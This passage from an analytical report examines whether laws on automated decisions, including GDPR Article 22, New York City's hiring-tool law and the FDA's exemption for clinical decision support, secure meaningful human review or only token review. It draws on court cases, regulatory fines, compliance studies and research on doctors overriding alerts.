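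The test may be met even when the reviewer is good. Anna and Ben, the invented reviewers with the same 2% override rate, would look alike to a court that asked only how often a bad score leads to a refusal. Anna finds 90% of the errors, but she too agrees with the software in almost all cases because it is usually right. The agency would be making automated decisions whichever of them the bank employed. This protects Ben's applicants but does not reward a bank for hiring Anna. A court could distinguish the two by asking why reviewers agree with the score, which would again require evidence about individual files.

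The judgment requires SCHUFA, the credit agency, to fit within one of Article 22's exceptions and give people an explanation, but the court did not decide whether the bank's own refusal also falls under the article. A bank with a nominal reviewer can therefore still argue that its part of the process is human. An agency that wants to stay outside the article needs its customers to rely less on its scores, or at least to say that they do. It could require them by contract to consider other factors. Some banks might respond by improving their review, while others might only add a box for the reviewer to tick.

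It is also unclear how far the reasoning applies to a lender that calculates its own scores. The CJEU described a risk of circumvention that arises when three parties are involved, whereas a bank that does its own scoring both knows the logic and makes the decision. The Ola judgment suggests that Dutch courts would apply the reasoning anyway, since Ola scored its own drivers.

Regulators and courts have continued to use Article 22 against credit scoring. According to PPC Land, an Austrian regulator ruled in September 2025 that automated credit scoring indicators were unlawful, and two months later a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld a regulator's order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers.

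### €825 million for having no reviewer

In August 2026, the AP fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty under Article 22 so far. Uber has appealed. According to DutchNews (2026), the only larger GDPR fine is the €1.2 billion Meta received in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States.

The case began when 171 French drivers complained to the French regulator through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* covers incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low passenger ratings, and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. The Dutch regulator (AP) also found that Uber had told drivers too little about this. Uber has since stopped the violations.

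The deactivations for which Uber was fined were automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention", according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator. The AP did not have to decide whether a reviewer had enough time, or whether two employees in Kraków had done more than follow the software. The statement lists temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings. It does not list permanent deactivations for fraud, which the Kraków team was supposed to decide. The fine therefore appears not to cover the decisions for which Uber had human review, which a court had called symbolic.

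Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, said that the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". The bank employee who presses the button does look at refusals. If regulators impose large penalties only when there is no reviewer, a firm could cynically conclude that hiring someone like him is enough to avoid them.

Under the regulators' guidelines and the 2023 judgment, a decision with token human review is still solely automated, so the AP could impose just as large a fine for it. A cautious firm would take that risk seriously, especially as the AP has published a draft saying that rubber stamps do not count. But the AP would need evidence that is much harder to gather, and the firm would have more to dispute on appeal. Until the AP wins such a case, the fine is good evidence that omitting human review is expensive, but only weak evidence that token review is.

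The same facts bear on whether Article 22 causes nominal review. If the prohibition strongly encouraged firms to add token reviewers, Uber should have had a person approve every deactivation from 2018. Its risk team could have pressed "confirm" on temporary suspensions for very little money, but according to the AP, Uber left those suspensions to software for four years. Perhaps Uber thought a temporary suspension too minor for Article 22, or perhaps it didn't expect anyone to enforce the article. Either way, the prohibition was too weak to make Uber add even a token reviewer for those suspensions.

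Uber's financial interests could explain why it employed reviewers for some decisions just as well as the law can. Uber loses a few days of commission if it wrongly suspends a driver, but it loses the driver altogether if the ban is permanent. A firm weighing only its own losses might therefore have people review permanent bans. This doesn't explain why software alone removed drivers with persistently low ratings, although Uber may not have minded losing those drivers.

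How Uber ended the violations would be better evidence. The threat of enforcement produced real review if Uber now has people who regularly reverse suspensions, but Article 22 has created the nominal reviewers its critics expect if the company only gave the Kraków team another queue.

### How much does a firm have to fear?

One aspect of the Amsterdam court's judgments makes it difficult for people to find out whether a review was nominal. The GDPR entitles people to information about automated decision-making and, "at least in those cases", about its logic. The court read this as covering only decisions that are fully automated under Article 22. A driver can therefore demand an explanation of the software only if no human took a meaningful part in the decision, but the firm holds the evidence of what the human did.

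Metikoš criticises this reading and points out that the Austrian regulator ordered an explanation in 2020 for a decision that was not fully automated. He objects that an algorithm can be crucial to a decision even when a person formally makes it. The narrow reading also makes a nominal reviewer more useful to a firm, because a firm that employs one can refuse to explain its software until someone wins a lawsuit. Uber's drivers lost in 2021, won in 2023 and were still waiting for their explanation that October. A union supported them, whereas the translator would be suing alone over an €8,000 loan.

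Uber's heavier duty to give reasons helps only people who reach court, but it changes what firms should record. Although a careless hospital may prefer not to log its reviews, a firm in Uber's position needs records, because without them the court may treat its reviewers as symbolic.

Courts could go further and make firms prove that their human review is real. The CJEU noted in the SCHUFA case that those who process personal data must be able to demonstrate compliance with the GDPR's basic principles. Zwenne contrasts this with the ordinary Dutch rule that whoever makes a claim must prove it, and quotes a March 2023 judgment in which the Amsterdam District Court required Facebook to prove that it had properly informed its users. If courts treated human review in the same way, a bank with no record of what its reviewers did would lose, even if the person challenging its decision knew nothing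 about the review.

Many people never complain. Nearly two in five people in the Netherlands did not know they could ask for a person to step in when software makes a decision about them, according to an AP survey reported by PPC Land.

Fines are rare even when people complain. Between 2018 and 2023 the AP imposed a fine in 0.03% of its cases. If that were the lender's yearly chance of being fined for nominal review, the fine needed to make meaningful review cheaper would rise from $15.7 million to $2.6 billion. The real chance is probably higher. The 0.03% covers all kinds of GDPR cases, many of them no doubt minor, and a regulator is more likely to pursue a firm that makes 100,000 decisions a year than one that lost a single email. By contrast, the AP has fined Uber four times since 2018. Article 22 may therefore deter a famous platform but have little effect on a medium-sized lender.

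The size of the fines is not the obstacle. The AP could have fined Uber up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, or about €1.78 billion, and it imposed a little under half of that.

Appeals reduce the threat further. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that almost 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far was either annulled or under challenge. The effect of appeals is smaller than this figure suggests, because it measures the value of the fines rather than their number. Meta's €1.2 billion fine, which is under appeal, and Amazon's €746 million fine, which a Luxembourg court sent back to the regulator, together equal about 27% of the total. A smaller firm with a smaller fine may have much less chance of escaping it.

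Even if the lender had a 40% chance of overturning any fine, the penalty needed at a 5% chance of detection would rise only from $15.7 million to about $26 million. Cutting the chance of detection from 5% to 0.03% has a far larger effect, multiplying the necessary penalty by more than 160.

Delay has a similar effect. The French drivers complained in 2020 about a system in use since 2018. The fine came in 2026, and the appeal could take years. If a firm can earn 8% a year on its money, paying a fine nine years after the conduct costs it half as much as paying immediately. Regulators may get slower, too. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, warned that complaints were increasing, partly because people use AI to write them, and that this was straining regulators' resources.

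Private claims could make up for some of this, since a single lawsuit can combine thousands of small losses. In a Dutch collective action in 2026, WIE International argues that Uber breaks Article 22 by letting software set drivers' pay and allocate their rides. The foundation can build on the 2023 appeal, where, as Metikoš notes, drivers also requested information about the software that matches them with passengers and sets fares. The court granted most of their requests, though it limited the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions with significant effects. But like the AP's fine, the foundation's case concerns decisions that software makes with no human reviewer, so a victory would not settle how much a firm should pay when a reviewer is careless.

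## Do employers use a human decision-maker to stay outside US algorithm laws?

Under New York City's law on hiring software, an employer can usually decide, without outside approval, that the law doesn't apply to it because of its recruiters' role. Uber, by contrast, had to convince a court in Amsterdam that its reviewers had contributed to its decisions.

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) applies to software that scores, ranks or classifies applicants, if the employer uses the output to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results online, and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice. The law doesn't require anyone to review the software's output. It is a threshold rule, like the one in the GDPR, because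 an employer whose recruiters keep enough discretion doesn't have to have the tool audited or notify candidates.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. In one of the city's examples, a tool selects 52% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants, which gives an impact ratio of about 0.84. The employer may keep using the tool whatever the ratio. But under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination, so a published audit can help someone sue.

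### How the city narrowed "substantially assist"

The city council left the phrase undefined. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, settled on a definition in April 2023. An employer is covered only if it uses the software's output in one of these ways:

- It relies on the output alone and considers nothing else.
- It gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
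- It uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's decision.

The DCWP's first draft, in September 2022, would also have covered output used to "modify" such a conclusion, but the agency dropped that word three months later. A recruiter who moves someone from the interview list to the reserve list after seeing a low score has arguably modified her conclusion without overruling it.

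An employer can easily satisfy the test of weight on paper. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that an employer can use AI to analyse candidates' voices and body language and stay outside the law if a couple of other factors count equally. Suppose an employer adds up three marks out of ten, one each from software, an interviewer and a recruiter who reads the CV. Maya gets 9 from the software and 7 from each person, a total of 23. Leo gets 4 from the software and 8 from each person, a total of 20. Maya gets the job although both people preferred Leo, because the software's marks vary more than theirs. The employer can say that the three marks have equal weight, and that the software overruled nobody because nobody had reached a conclusion before the marks were added up.

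An employer can't avoid the city's law just by having a manager make the final choice. Under the city's guidance, screening at any stage counts, so an employer that lets software reject four-fifths of applicants must comply even if managers interview the rest. To fall outside the law, it has to give people a bigger part in the screening, but the rule doesn't specify how much time, training or authority those people need. The hiring manager in the ICO's report, who only glanced at candidates with a red score, would still be relying on the score alone, but an outsider would have to watch him work to know that.

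*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) describes how the definition became so narrow. The researchers interviewed 16 people working with the law, mostly auditors, and read 46 public comments on the proposed rules. Civil society groups often asked the city to remove the "substantially assist" criterion because they expected employers to use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep it. Interviewees who knew about the drafting said that software vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. The researchers conclude that most companies ended up considering their tools exempt, but they do not give a count. Neither the auditors nor the researchers are neutral, since auditors earn more from a wider law and some of the researchers had commented on the rules.

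### 391 employers and 18 audits

The best-known attempt to measure compliance is *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers. They spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website, LinkedIn page and Indeed page for an audit or a notice, but did not apply for jobs. The researchers checked what the students found and wrote to the employers to ask what the students had missed.

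| | Employers | Audits found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates. When the researchers compiled the list they sampled from, they also included employers already known to have published audits, so 5% may overestimate the share of employers that had posted one.

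The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a public audit may use no such software, may not have heard of the law or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have sent its notices by email, or posted its audit where the students couldn't find it. It may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its tool falls outside the definition, or it may have paid for an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds nothing can't tell whether the employer had to publish anything.

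The researchers sent a survey to 387 employers, and 26 completed it. Of those, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. This is suggestive but hard to interpret, because an employer would give that answer if it used no software or if its recruiters approved whatever the software recommended. Employers with something to hide also had little reason to reply.

A few public statements come closer to showing that employers use human discretion to avoid the law. Some companies told applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools. That alone doesn't exempt them, because the law also covers tools whose score outweighs every other factor. Another company published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool did not meet the legal definition.

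Other employers seem to have broken the law without claiming any exemption. Several auditors said that clients had paid to have a covered tool audited and then declined to post the audit. They also said that many tools, perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8, yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were that low. Employers with bad results were probably withholding them to avoid discrimination claims. Such an employer might find it useful to say that its recruiters make the decisions, but it would do so to hide the audit rather than to save money on reviewers.

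### A regulator that checked the wrong companies

The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use is a separate violation, so a year of unlawful use could cost about $547,000. With a 1% chance of getting caught, an employer would expect to pay less than $5,500. Publishing a bad audit could easily cost more. In 2023, a tutoring company agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a federal claim that its software rejected older applicants. If publishing the audit raised the chance of a similar settlement by five percentage points, the expected cost would be about $18,000.

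The chance of getting caught seems to have been low. New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff made test complaints to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the DCWP. The DCWP had found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

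All 32 companies had published an audit, so the review left out employers that had published nothing because they said their recruiters made the decisions. Those employers matter most for this question.

The DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to use interviews and software demonstrations, which could show how much weight recruiters actually give a score. But it declined to set up a process to find violations that nobody has complained about. Applicants rarely know how an employer used a score, which makes it hard for them to complain.

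Enforcement may be getting tougher. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects the DCWP to be more aggressive across its work under Commissioner Sam Levine, with more money and staff. If inspectors start asking employers to prove their exemptions, some will probably begin publishing audits, and their number would roughly indicate how many exemption claims were false.

### California asks what the reviewer does

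California's privacy regulator, the CPPA, also narrowed its definition during drafting. In 2023 it proposed to regulate any system that facilitates human decision-making "in whole or in part", according to the National Law Review. A later draft covered technology that replaces human decisions or "substantially facilitate[s]" them, meaning that the technology's output was a key factor in the decision. The final rule applies only where a business uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement". Some commenters still found this too broad, but the CPPA disagreed.

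Faegre Drinker explains that a tool falls outside the final rule only if a human reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision on that basis. An employer can meet the first condition with a training course and the last with a job description. Only the analysis requires work on every application, and the definition sets no minimum time for it.

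The table applies these definitions to an employer in four situations. Its recruiters have the knowledge and authority that California demands.

| How the employer uses the score | New York City | California, 2023 proposal | California, "key factor" draft | California, final rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software rejects people and nobody looks | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A recruiter confirms each rejection without reading the application | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
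| A recruiter analyses everything, but the score counts most | Covered | Covered | Covered | Exempt |
| A recruiter analyses everything, and the score counts as much as two other factors | Exempt | Covered | Arguable | Exempt |

New York exempts employers that give the score less weight, while California exempts those that review carefully, even if the score remains the most important factor. California's exemption therefore comes closer to rewarding meaningful review, but such review may cost more than the exemption saves. Suppose an employer receives 10,000 applications a year and pays recruiters $60 an hour. Spending ten minutes on each application would cost $100,000, and spending ten seconds would cost about $1,700. If giving notices and handling applicants' opt-outs and requests for information would cost $40,000, the employer would not pay for careful review just to avoid those duties,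 but it might pay for ten seconds if it expected nobody to check. The exemption would then go mostly to employers that already reviewed applications carefully and to those that falsely claimed to.

Nobody can yet observe which group is larger. The CPPA's board approved the rules on 24 July 2025, and Lowenstein Sandler expected them to take effect from 1 January 2026. But businesses already using the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

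### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law before it took effect. The governor signed the new law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it. It applies when automated technology "materially influence[s]" an important decision about a person, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Proskauer lists hiring, promotion and pay among the decisions that employers should check.

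A score can materially influence a recruiter even if they read every application, so adding a recruiter should be a less reliable way to avoid Colorado's law than California's. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* also lists human review among the new Colorado law's main elements. Employers covered by the law could therefore also be tempted to supply a nominal reviewer in order to comply.

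### Claiming discretion without changing the review

New York's experience is good evidence that a definition based on human discretion is hard to enforce, but weaker evidence that employers abuse it. Some employers publish nothing for an innocent reason, such as having given up the software. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs because of the law. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) suggests that other employers did the same. Others may have kept the software and told recruiters to rely on it less, which would be an improvement if the recruiters judge applicants well.

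Even a false claim of exemption doesn't necessarily make human review worse. Wright and colleagues knew of no vendor whose software fully replaced human discretion in hiring, so most employers already had recruiters in the process. An employer could avoid the law by describing those recruiters' work differently, without hiring a nominal reviewer or reducing the time recruiters spend on review. Applicants would lose the audit and the notice, but their applications would get the same attention as before.

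Because the law applies to jobs based in the city, a researcher could test whether it changes the review itself by studying a national employer that uses the same software to fill jobs in New York and Boston. The researcher could compare how long recruiters in each city spend on each application, and how often they advance someone with a low score, before and after July 2023. If New York's recruiters started opening applications for a few seconds each, just long enough to support their employer's claim that they made the decisions, the law would have produced nominal review. It would have produced a false label if the employer began making that claim while the recruiters changed nothing. None of these studies had such records.

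## Do US rules on clinical decision support secure real review by doctors?

Under US law, a program that advises doctors can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if it lets them check the reasons for its advice. This is similar to New York's exemption for employers whose recruiters keep enough discretion.

The offer dates from the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. A company may have to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a medical device is safe and effective before selling it. If the company's program is not a device, it can sell the program without asking the FDA.

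### The four criteria

The statute, available from govinfo, excludes advisory software from the definition of a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. The maker does not intend the software to acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. The maker intends it to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
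3. The maker intends it to support or give recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. The maker intends it to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, and does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

The first criterion excludes software that analyzes brain scans from the exemption, however carefully a radiologist checks the result. The exemption is meant for programs that work from records and guidelines, such as one that warns a doctor that two drugs interact.

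Only the fourth criterion concerns oversight. It makes the exemption an unusual threshold rule. The Cures Act exempts a program because of what its maker intends the reviewer to be able to do, while California's privacy rules exempt a business because of what its reviewer does.

The FDA can withdraw the exemption for a particular kind of software if it finds that the software's use would probably have serious consequences for patients' health. It must then consider whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the software's advice. Even then, the statute does not require the FDA to consider whether they actually review it.

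### What the FDA wants doctors to see

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 6 January and corrected slightly on 29 January, explains how a maker can meet the fourth criterion. It recommends telling doctors:

- what the program is for, and which professionals and patients it suits;
- what information it needs, and how to obtain it;
- how the maker developed and tested it, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies, in plain language;
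- what the program knows and doesn't know about the individual patient, such as a missing test result.

The guidance is not binding, and a maker can choose another approach if it enables independent review.

Software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, because the FDA thinks a doctor is unlikely to have enough time to review its advice. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, therefore counts as a device. The FDA also says that urgency makes automation bias worse. The law firm Cooley objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work, and that the FDA's only source on automation bias is a 2004 paper from an aeronautics institute. The experiments with wrong AI advice are better evidence that the bias exists in medicine, though they don't show whether urgency makes it worse.

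This exclusion depends on how urgently the patient needs a decision, not on how much time the doctor has. When a specialist chooses a long-term treatment for kidney disease, the decision may be able to wait for days, but she may have only four minutes before her next appointment.

### From a list of options to a single answer

The FDA's previous guidance, from September 2022, was stricter about programs that give one answer. According to the transcript published by Innolitics, the agency thought doctors were more likely to accept an answer without considering other information when a program gave only one than when it gave a list. It therefore treated single answers as directing doctors rather than supporting them, so programs that gave them failed the third criterion.

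| | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation instead of a list | Device | Device, but the FDA won't enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Risk score for a disease | Device | The FDA won't enforce the rules for some scores |
| Urgent decisions | Device | Device |
| Explaining the method | Summarise the logic or methods | Summarise the general approach, in as much detail as suits the user |

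Under the 2026 guidance, a program can recommend one specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The FDA still considers such a program a device if it gives a specific directive, but has chosen not to enforce the device rules, a policy it calls enforcement discretion. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that this lets the agency change its mind later, and that it revised its policy without first seeking public comment.

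The law firm Covington notes that the guidance does not explain how a software maker should decide that only one option is clinically appropriate. This is a serious gap for human review because a doctor who is shown one antibiotic has to check whether the program was right to leave out the others, which she can't see on the screen.

The 2022 policy may not have protected her much better. It allowed ranked lists, so a software maker could put its preferred antibiotic first and add two more below it. A doctor in a hurry could then prescribe the first one.

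### Two lists of options

The FDA illustrates the fourth criterion with paired examples. One exempt program lists treatments for a patient with end-stage kidney disease. It identifies the clinical guidelines it uses, shows how the patient's details match the guidelines' criteria, and flags any expected information missing from the record.

Another program uses the radiologist's written report, rather than the image itself, to list follow-up options after a woman's annual mammogram. The maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics and published a summary of its performance. But the program doesn't adequately disclose which parts of the record it considered, or which most influenced its recommendations. Doctors also can't see details of the training cases, such as breast density and ethnicity, that would help them judge whether the results apply to their patients. The FDA therefore considers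 it a device.

In both examples, the FDA assumes that the doctor will have "sufficient time and training", but nobody has to check this. Suppose a kidney specialist glances at the first list for five seconds and picks the top treatment. The program stays exempt despite her nominal review, because she could have read the guidelines. Another doctor reviews the mammogram program's options meaningfully, spending twenty minutes comparing them with the patient's full history and rejecting the first two. That program is still a device because she could not see how it reached its answer.

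The maker of the mammogram program could free itself from device regulation by publishing the missing details. Those details might help a conscientious doctor a great deal, but the maker would be freed even if every doctor ignored them.

The FDA says that makers may "in some cases" need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the fourth criterion. Such a test would show whether doctors can understand the explanation under test conditions, but not whether they read it on a ward.

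Drawing the line this way is defensible because the FDA regulates products, while hospitals decide how many patients each doctor sees. If the exemption depended on actual review, the same program could be exempt in a quiet clinic and regulated as a device in a crowded one, and its maker would have to monitor its customers' staff to know which rules applied.

The split also changes the incentive for nominal review. The hypothetical lender saved money with ten-second reviews because it both needed the reviewers and paid their wages. Here the maker pays to write the explanation and the hospital pays for the doctor's time, but only the maker gains from the exemption. The Cures Act therefore gives hospitals no added reason to hurry doctors or to slow them down.

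### Most warnings get a click

Drug interaction warnings show what happens when doctors are free to check the advice they receive. These warnings appear when a doctor prescribes a drug that could react badly with another, and the doctor can cancel the prescription or override the warning. The FDA lists them among the functions that can be exempt.

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of drug interaction warnings. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. Researchers often blame alert fatigue, in which people who see too many irrelevant warnings stop paying attention to warnings altogether.

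A doctor who dismisses every warning unread is carrying out a nominal review, just as the bank reviewer was when he always agreed with the software. Although she overrides the software instead of agreeing with it, her response would be the same whatever the warning said.

Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, measured how quickly doctors dismiss a warning. A hospital campus in Singapore introduced a warning that a patient had had a urinary catheter for a long time and might get an infection. The doctor could order its removal, record a reason for keeping it, or dismiss the warning. Over 20 months, 1,152 doctors saw 66,049 warnings and dismissed 91.2%. They dismissed 72.5% of all the warnings in under three seconds and 13% in under one second, which is too fast to read the text. Doctors took an average of 5.9 seconds to respond to their first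 warning and 2.4 seconds to respond to their sixtieth. Senior specialists responded in much the same way as interns.

These figures may make the doctors look more careless than they were. A dismissed warning came back whenever a doctor reopened the patient's record, so there were about 35 warnings per patient. A doctor who dismissed a repeat in two seconds may have read the first warning. Doctors also acted on 5,813 warnings, about three per patient, so they may eventually have considered most of the catheters.

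### Are doctors right to override?

Doctors are right to dismiss many warnings quickly. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025), two pharmacists checked 647 warnings, nearly all of which the software had rated as highly severe, and judged the content of 17.3% inappropriate. For example, 28 warned of dangerous potassium levels from products that contain very little potassium. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026), doctors at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston described similar problems. Opioids can cause itching, and if someone once recorded this as an allergy, a warning appears with every new opioid order.

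Estimates of how often doctors are right to override warnings vary widely. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that appropriateness depended on the type of warning. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), reports their figures for appropriate overrides: 63.4% to 100% for allergy warnings, 0% to 95% for drug interaction warnings, and 14.3% to 57% for warnings about elderly patients.

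An American study, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, examined 496 overridden drug interaction warnings from 2009 to 2011 and judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. The clinics had already removed many unimportant warnings. However, the study sampled only the 62 clinicians who overrode warnings most often, so others may have done better.

Even a high share of appropriate overrides doesn't prove that doctors read the warnings. Suppose 80 of a doctor's 100 warnings are irrelevant, and she dismisses all 100 unread. An expert would judge 80% of her overrides appropriate, although she missed all 20 that mattered. The useful figure is the share of important warnings that doctors act on, which corresponds to a loan reviewer's catch rate.

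*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of warnings. Only three reported whether overrides were appropriate, and only one reported how it measured alert fatigue.

Doctors can be more selective when the warnings are better. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers five years and 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes might make painkillers such as ibuprofen riskier. Doctors accepted 63% of the warnings. The study's figures imply that they accepted 96% when the patient had no previous prescription for such a painkiller, but only 40% when the patient had one. That difference would not appear if doctors dismissed every warning unread. Those who rejected warnings may have reasoned that the patient had already taken the drug safely,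 though some may have been renewing a prescription out of habit.

The warnings in these studies mostly apply fixed rules, so they are an imperfect guide to how doctors treat AI recommendations on the ward. *Pharmacogenomic panel testing for personalized supportive oncology* (2026) reports that doctors at a cancer clinic spent a median of seven seconds on gene-based warnings, but there were only 26 warnings. One doctor in Boston wanted AI that could interpret a warning in the context of the patient's whole record. If that made warnings more reliable, doctors might start to read them, or they might still leave them unread but accept them instead of dismissing them.

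### Why hospitals keep warnings that nobody reads

Khan and Schnipper also interviewed seven people who design or approve warnings at the Boston hospital. A member of the information systems team first wanted to know whether a warning appeared when it was supposed to, and thought a 20% acceptance rate among doctors was "really good". A committee member said the balance tilted towards too many warnings. Another feared that without a warning someone would miss a problem, leading to a safety incident or a citation from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals.

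The committee gets the blame when a warning is missing, but doctors lose time to the unnecessary ones. Each warning takes so little time that the total is easy to overlook. Khan and Schnipper cite a large academic health system whose inpatient software produced 53,106 interrupting warnings a month. Clinicians spent about 71 hours a month on them, or just under five seconds per warning.

So fear of regulators can contribute to nominal review, although the interviews can't show how much. Only 22 of the roughly 450 people the researchers contacted agreed to talk, and those 22 may have agreed because they had stronger views than their colleagues.

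An earlier federal programme may have had a larger effect. A 2009 law rewarded hospitals for making "meaningful use" of electronic records. According to the AHRQ review, the programme's second stage required them to keep drug interaction and allergy checks switched on throughout the reporting period. This ensured that warnings appeared, whether or not doctors read them. Software companies also needed products that worked in many hospitals, so they had less room to tailor warnings to each one.

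The Cures Act exemption has failed to secure careful review, but doctors would probably dismiss as many warnings without it. American doctors already overrode 60% of interaction warnings between 2009 and 2011, years before Congress passed the exemption, and it doesn't apply in Singapore.

Some hospitals make warnings harder to ignore. In a hospital described in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), mandatory warnings stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, ordinary warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 1%. The difference is partly because the hospital reserved mandatory warnings for the most serious mistakes. Blocking a prescription can prevent harm, but it doesn't show that the doctor judged the case independently, since she may have given up because the software would not let her continue.

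### The case for a light touch

Supporters of the exemption can argue that a useful program helps patients even if doctors ignore most of its advice. The US Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, warned the FDA in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that rules that were too strict or too lax could delay patients' access to good tools and discourage investment.

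Some evidence suggests that the tools are useful. The AHRQ review concluded with moderate confidence that ordering drugs by computer with decision support reduces medication errors, and with low confidence that it prevents harm to patients. However, the combined results of the controlled trials it relied on most were not statistically significant. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a review of research up to the end of 2024, describes the effect of interaction checkers on patients as unproven.

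Another defence is that doctors already owe their patients a duty of care, whether or not a program counts as a device, but this duty doesn't give them more time. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that American clinicians dismissed 57.6 million warnings about harmful drug effects in 2014. By that estimate, 5.5 million of the dismissals were inappropriate and led to about 196,600 injuries, or one injury for every 293 warnings dismissed overall.

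If seven more seconds on each warning were enough to prevent that injury, doctors would spend 34 minutes reading for each injury avoided, which is clearly worth it. If a proper check takes two minutes, they would spend nearly ten hours, which may be too much if the injury is only a rash. The time spent per injury avoided would halve if the hospital removed half of the warnings and all of those were irrelevant. Removing irrelevant warnings may therefore do more to secure real review than reminding doctors of their duty.

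Provider groups doubt that doctors can do all the checking. They have told the FDA that makers are best placed to evaluate devices that use generative AI and should be responsible for their safety (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). These groups have an interest in moving liability away from their members, and a doctor may be able to judge one recommendation without being able to judge the whole product. But if the groups are right, an on-screen explanation often won't be enough for the independent review described in the Cures Act.

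### Do makers design for the exemption?

According to the law firm Covington, the FDA's 2022 guidance seemed to require software makers to list several options for every situation, even if only one was appropriate. A maker that added two inferior antibiotics to meet this requirement would have given doctors only the appearance of a choice.

The exemption can also improve a program by requiring its maker to explain the sources and show how they apply to the patient, which a careful doctor would want anyway. Judging by DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, showing the doctor the relevant guideline could help, while pages of text about algorithms might not. Gonzalez and Newberger thought the disclosures expected in 2022 were almost impossible to provide, and they welcome the FDA's new emphasis on avoiding information overload. But they worry that risk scores could harm patients if the makers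 haven't properly tested them.

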